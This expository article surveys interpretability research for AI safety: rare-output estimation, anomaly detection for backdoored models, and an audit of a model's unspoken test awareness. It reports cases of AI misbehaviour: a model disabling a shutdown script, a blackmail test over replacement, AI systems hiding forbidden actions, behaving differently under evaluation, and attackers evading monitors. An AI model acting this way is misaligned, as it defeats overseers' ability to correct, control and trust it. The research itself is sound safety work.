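The advantage could be enormous when the mechanism has a lot of structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the same probability by counting catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

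These explanations are meant for algorithms, and people may find them as incomprehensible as the network. ARC also does not require the estimator to be able to check them. This is a disadvantage compared with proofs, because a bad heuristic explanation can produce a reassuring but false estimate. ARC hopes to get reliable explanations by developing them alongside the network during training.

#### Random networks

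In May 2026, ARC researchers Wu, Lecomte and colleagues beat sampling on plain layered networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method calculates how each layer changes the statistics of the activations, without running any inputs through the network. For example, if a neuron's total input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output after the ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The method starts with averages and covariances and adds higher-order terms for greater accuracy.

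In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling, though the theory predicts that it would do better than sampling in wider networks.

The method was particularly good at rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, it estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%. An event that rare would usually not appear in 5,695 random samples.

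Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no good guarantees for trained networks. They suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) could not find the structured part in a network with 432 parameters. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* also lists the need to handle realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask ChatGPT, which nobody can describe with a simple formula.

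### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) described a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behaviour, a tester would have to write documents from 2032 that convince the model, which may detect small inconsistencies. Low-probability estimation makes this easier because the tester can randomise the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name, so that a few of the possible documents would be convincing. An estimator might then find three neurons that each check one detail and predict that the model would misbehave if they were all active, even if nobody has found a document that activates all three.

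Existing methods are much cruder. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used each method to estimate how often a chosen token would be the model's top prediction on random text generated from eight simple recipes. The true probabilities, which they measured with about four billion samples per recipe and model, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use only about as much computation as 65,536 runs of the model.

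Two of the methods use importance sampling, which samples more of the inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for the bias. If an input is a thousand times more likely in the new sample than in the original source, it gets a thousandth of the weight. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each final activation into two parts and combines the first part from one input with the second from another. If the parts are independent, 65,536 inputs provide over four billion combinations.

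Importance sampling gave the best results, followed by the decomposition, and both beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, but we can easily estimate that output's probability by treating the function's output as random.

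The ranking also depended on a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor would not know. Wu and Hilton applied it to each method's estimates because many were exactly zero, which the scoring formula could not handle. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) retested the methods with a score that allows zeros. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the decomposition tended to overestimate their probabilities.

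Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that approaches the rare output in stages. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the chosen token, makes varied copies of them and repeats the process with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the activations pass each of eight stages, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁸. This method was generally the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. The decomposition did better when underestimates counted much more, as they probably should in a safety audit.

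The new method draws its activations from a fitted distribution, which may produce extreme values more or less often than real inputs do. More importantly, both this method and the decomposition use only the model's final activations, not the steps that lead to them. They can estimate some probabilities that are too small to measure by sampling, but they are still far from finding Hilton's three neurons. The experiments also covered only single tokens after random text, whereas a real catastrophe would probably involve a long series of actions.

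### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Even if nobody can find or estimate the exceptions in advance, it may be possible to catch them as they happen. Mechanistic anomaly detection starts by finding an explanation for the model's behaviour on trusted inputs, where people are satisfied that the model works as it should. When the model later receives a new input, the detector checks whether the same explanation accounts for the output and raises an alarm if it doesn't.

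Suppose c = 0 in every trusted input to the two-route network. The explanation is that the a-neuron equals a, the b-neuron is inactive and the output equals the a-neuron. The table shows what happens when c = 1.

| a | b | a-neuron | b-neuron | Output | What the explanation fails to account for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The a-neuron should be 1 |
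| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The b-neuron is active |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The b-neuron is active and the a-neuron should be 1 |

The detector catches three of the four cases, even if nobody suspects that c matters or has seen an example with c = 1. To catch the first case too, it would have to measure the a-neuron's total input before the ReLU, which is −1 in that case and never negative on trusted inputs.

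This works only if the trusted set contains no inputs with c = 1. Otherwise, a full explanation of the trusted behaviour will include the b-neuron, and the detector will treat the second route as normal.

#### Experiments with language models

Nobody has a full explanation of a real model's trusted behaviour, so researchers have used statistical substitutes. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes an early detector that fits a bell curve to probe outputs on trusted examples and flags inputs whose probe outputs fall far from its centre.

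In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many such detectors. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. Each detector had to tell the two kinds of prompt apart after seeing only easy questions with names from the first group. Its score was the chance that it would rate a random faulty-rule prompt as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5.

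The best detectors scored 1.0 on several arithmetic tasks, but the average score for judging the sentiment of a text was close to 0.5 for both Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked well for every model and task. Scores were usually better in an earlier version of the test that had only one name in each group, probably because the detectors could recognise the name.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) got much better results by changing a model's weights instead of examining its activations. The method makes many small random changes to the weights and records how the model's loss on each input changes. The losses on two pictures of aeroplanes should rise and fall together if both depend on a wing detector, and more independently if the model recognises one of them by a hidden trigger.

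They tested this on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model. One language model gave a hostile reply whenever the user's biography suggested that they were a software engineer. The new method scored 0.98 on the same scale, while four detectors based on activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76. It also scored 1.0 on a model trained to hide its backdoor from such detectors. The method needs far more computation than examining activations, and its success on planted backdoors does not guarantee that it would detect a second mechanism that arose naturally.

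#### Harmless anomalies

An input can be unusual without being dangerous. In the two-route network, c = 1 might indicate a new type of scan for which b is the correct feature. The detector would correctly report a different mechanism, but someone would still have to decide whether that mechanism was acceptable.

Harmless differences also make real anomalies harder to find. Johnston and colleagues deliberately used harder questions and new names in their test prompts, so even the normal prompts differed from the trusted examples. In a set of science questions, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted data but over 99% were "false" in the test, and the detectors did little better than guessing. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested an image classifier, pictures from an unfamiliar dataset formed their own groups, separate from both normal and backdoored images. A method that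 flags everything unfamiliar will raise many alarms when people start using a model in new ways.

Rare anomalies can also be hard to find among false alarms. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest, as one option, setting the threshold so that it flags 5% of trusted inputs, which means about 50,000 false alarms per million normal inputs. Investigating them all is feasible only if the next check takes little effort.

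### Doubts about ARC's programme

In a published exchange about ARC's plans, a critic agreed that heuristic explanations were worth studying but saw little evidence that they should be the foundation for so much else. Surprise accounting is a way to score an explanation once someone has made good assumptions about which parts of a network are independent, but it doesn't provide a way to find those assumptions. The critic wanted more experiments on real networks, for example to learn what to assume about the neurons that recognise the texture of a cat's fur.

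Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda so far and conceded that ARC had focused too much on its most specific ideas. Hilton added that ARC's research had since become less tied to those ideas, but still defended looking for mathematical explanations instead of stories that people can follow. The critic's point about experiments remains strong, because ARC's clearest success is on random networks, where independence is a much safer assumption than in trained ones.

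In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, divides the programme into two bets. The first is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he gives less than even odds. He estimates a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that this will become clear within six to twelve months.

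## Deciding whether the evidence is enough for a given use

How much evidence an explanation needs depends on how people will use it, and especially on whether anyone would notice if it were false. A tool that is wrong a third of the time can still help an engineer who checks everything it suggests, but it is no help to someone who has to promise that a model will never do something.

| Use | Claim it depends on | Evidence that is enough |
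|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | Possible presence | A readable label or description, provided someone tests it afterwards |
| Debugging one failure | Effect on that input | An experiment that separates the proposed cause from others, and a second kind of evidence for it |
| Monitoring a model in use | Presence whenever the behaviour occurs | Measured rates of misses and false alarms on realistic inputs, including attempts to evade the monitor |
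| Auditing before release | Effect, and exclusivity as far as the search went | A search that finds planted problems, with a stated limit on what it could have missed |
| Assuring that a model will never do something | Full generality | A proof that covers the whole scope, or a safeguard that works even if the explanation is false |

### What each use demands

Natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in a few paragraphs of text, are useful for generating hypotheses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. An attribution graph, which takes more work to produce, supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but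 only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

Debugging needs more evidence, but only about something that has already happened. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model switched to it, and hardly mentioned any other foreign language. One prompt contained the word "vodka", which could have explained the Russian, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. They did not have to show that nothing else ever causes language switching. If the descriptions had been wrong,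 the researchers would have wasted some time searching.

A monitor has to work on inputs nobody has examined, including ones designed to get past it. If a monitor catches 99% of harmful requests and its misses are independent, an attacker who tries 100 different versions of a request has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Compute also limits which tools can serve as monitors. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical for more than around ten thousand tokens of a single transcript. Probes and sparse autoencoders need much less compute. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach warns that if developers reward a model for activations with harmless-looking descriptions, the model may learn to satisfy the tool that writes the descriptions, which would make them useless for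 audits.

Auditors can test their tools on a model with a known problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and asked AI agents to find the cause of its odd behaviour. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do so even without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the result depended on the layer. Explanations from an autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but never reward models, so an auditor with only that autoencoder might have found the biases without learning why the model had them.

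Assurance is the most demanding use because a model can pass every test of its behaviour and still be able to do what it should not. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The models scored lower on questions about this knowledge, but most of the unlearning methods appeared to have hidden it instead of removing it. Today, any guarantee about a large model has to come from outside the model, for example from denying the model access to the systems it could damage.

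### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves the same way in the test as it does in use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and auditors can normally tell that it has recognised the test only if its written output mentions this. In its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to look for signs that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it in its output.

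One test checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is going to replace it and is having an affair. In the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. Yet one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

#### What the researchers measured

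To measure how common this was, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description for each. Another model then judged whether each description showed awareness of a test. They counted a transcript as "aware" if at least one of its 50 descriptions showed this awareness. When two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand, their judgments matched the judging model's 97% of the time.

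That agreement offers limited reassurance, because a judge that wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions would raise at least one false alarm in about 78% of transcripts. In a control set of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for coding, the method flagged only two (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. False alarms are evidently rare on ordinary coding work.

The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. Dubach reports 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems. But the control had only 50 transcripts, two of which were flagged, so the true rate in ordinary use could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation with a rate just above 5% might therefore not differ from ordinary use.

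#### How they corroborated it

Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is in a test. The researchers instead changed things that ought to make the belief stronger or weaker, and checked whether their measurements followed. Besides comparing evaluations with ordinary use, they did two experiments:

- **Steering.** They took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that told it about a test and on a matching prompt that did not. Adding this difference to the activations raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered it.
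- **Realistic prompts.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Neither experiment is decisive. Steering adds a "test" signal to the same activations the autoencoder takes as input, so the descriptions might change even if the model's belief did not. Rewriting a prompt removes clues from the text, so the descriptions would also change if the autoencoder were producing them from those clues rather than from the model's belief. But the experiments have different weaknesses, and a single error would have to be quite elaborate to produce both results as well as the low rate on ordinary coding work.

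#### What the audit established

The audit is good evidence that Opus 4.6 sometimes represented being in a test without writing it down. This supports the presence claim on the ladder, but whether the suspicion changed the model's behaviour is a separate claim, which Anthropic had tested on an earlier model. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but misbehaved about 8% of the time when researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from its activations. This is evidence that test awareness affected Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, and a reason to check whether it also affected Opus 4.6's.

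The audit cannot show that the model had no such suspicions elsewhere. If the suspicion were present at 1% of the tokens in a response, and the autoencoder always described it correctly there, a random sample of 50 tokens would still miss it about 60% of the time. Something like this seems to have happened on the blackmail test, where the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote that it might be in a test. Even the descriptions of tokens next to those remarks did not mention the suspicion.

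The number of transcripts is another limit. Discounting the two conversations about designing evaluations, the researchers found no real case among 50 coding transcripts. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could be as high as 6%, even with a perfect detector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also point out that some information, such as the trigger of a planted backdoor, may be impossible for the autoencoder to put into words. They recommend using the measurements to compare evaluations with each other, and warn that a rate of 20% does not mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

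### Whether anyone needs a full explanation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that he wanted researchers to be able to examine a model much as doctors scan a brain, and his goal was for them to reliably detect most problems by 2027. He conceded that researchers had found only a small fraction of the concepts in a model, and that very powerful AI might arrive before the tools were ready. Detecting most problems is a suitable standard for an audit, but it would not support a promise that a model will never behave in a particular way.

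Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied to hopes of this kind a few weeks later in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that interpretability should be one of several layers of defence, because no single method is likely to be reliable enough. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him that year, summed up Nanda's view of the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead". Nanda, quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, blames "all kinds of complexities and messiness" inside models, which he does not expect anyone to understand well enough to give robust guarantees. He still thinks partial understanding is useful.

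#### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had given up on complete reverse-engineering as its goal. It would instead judge its work by "proxy tasks", measurable problems that stand in for something that matters to safety. Its reasons included the rapid progress of AI and the field's mixed record, but it thought the strongest argument was that the new approach seemed to be having an impact. One case study was its work on sparse autoencoders. The team had worked on these for much of 2024 and had made them more accurate, but could not say what a given reconstruction error meant for someone using one. It learned more from trying them on tasks. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built from a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar inputs better, but this was mostly false.

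The team also found that simple methods often worked. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutting down took priority over finishing its task, it always complied, so they did not need to look inside the model. In a companion post, Google DeepMind lists investigating why a model took a harmful action among the main uses of interpretability, and says such investigations do not require near-complete understanding.

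*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that ambitious interpretability work might succeed with more time, and that part of the field should continue with it. It also concedes that a proxy task can mislead. For example, a lie detector that only recognises statements like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test and still miss strategic deception.

Critics doubted that researchers can choose important work this way. One commenter on the post pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be used for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that when interpretability competes with simpler methods on a task, the work that survives is whatever performs best, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. It adds that natural language autoencoders make poor monitors, since nobody can trace which part of an activation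 led to a description. This objection matters little for debugging, where researchers can confirm the cause another way. It is much stronger for claims about untested inputs, because a good task score does not show when the method will stop working.

#### Anthropic's change of direction

A year later, Anthropic's team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

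One reason is that reading what models write is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to find out what led to particular incidents. The team is also continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

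According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the update, Anthropic acknowledges that methods for monitoring a model's activations are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. But they can already help catch problems that reading the outputs would miss. This matches the Opus 4.6 audit, in which the autoencoder revealed suspicions that the model had not written down but missed some that it had written down.

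Some researchers have become more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability. Cammarata, who defended the study of single neurons in an essay, thinks the outlook may be far better than it had seemed.

#### ARC's bet

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is still looking for full explanations, though not proofs. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will fail before AI is broadly superhuman. In that case, an audit might show that a model is misaligned when nobody has a good way to fix it.

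Christiano argues that people could use a full explanation of a model to predict where its good behaviour will stop. Someone who knows why a model gives true answers in training could work out whether it will also do so outside training, or only when it detects signs that it is being trained. Tests cannot settle this if the model can distinguish them from real use. ARC would also use the explanations to change how models are trained.

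He calls other alignment work valuable, thinks many people should do it, and describes ARC's approach as a backup. He expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover only slightly, for example from 20% to 19.6%, though he considers that an exceptional return for one organisation.

The companies and ARC agree that nobody can fully explain a large model today. They disagree about how likely full explanations are to arrive in time and how badly people will need them. The companies have the better case on debugging and audits, where partial explanations have already led people to causes they could confirm. But a method that works well for those uses may still not be good enough for assurance, and the companies' new priorities include no substitute for a full explanation in that use.

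### Questions to ask about a published claim

Readers can use these questions to evaluate any claim that a model uses the right features. Each question comes from a case where a convincing explanation failed.

1. **Which inputs does the claim cover?** "The network uses a" is true of the two-route network when c = 0 and false when c = 1.
2. **Did the researchers test the label on new data, including inputs that certainly have the property?** Neurons in BERT seemed to change their meaning between datasets, and a feature for words that start with S was not active on "short".
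3. **What does the same method find in a random network?** Labels for random networks scored about as well as labels for trained ones.
4. **Does the model use the feature in normal operation?** A probe can read information that the model ignores, and a patch can activate a pathway that is normally dormant.
5. **Does the result survive a different ablation?** The scores of published circuits often changed significantly when researchers varied the method.
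6. **Which rival explanation did the experiment rule out?** One tiny XOR network had 45,543 interpretations that matched it perfectly.
7. **What was the worst case, and how hard did anyone look for it?** The indirect-object circuit did worst on ordinary sentences about kisses and necklaces, which its average score had hidden.
8. **How many of the tests were independent?** A hundred thousand sentences from 15 templates may amount to only 15 tests.
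9. **If there is a proof, does it cover the reasons or only the outputs?** A proof that the two-route network almost always outputs a would not reveal that it sometimes uses b.
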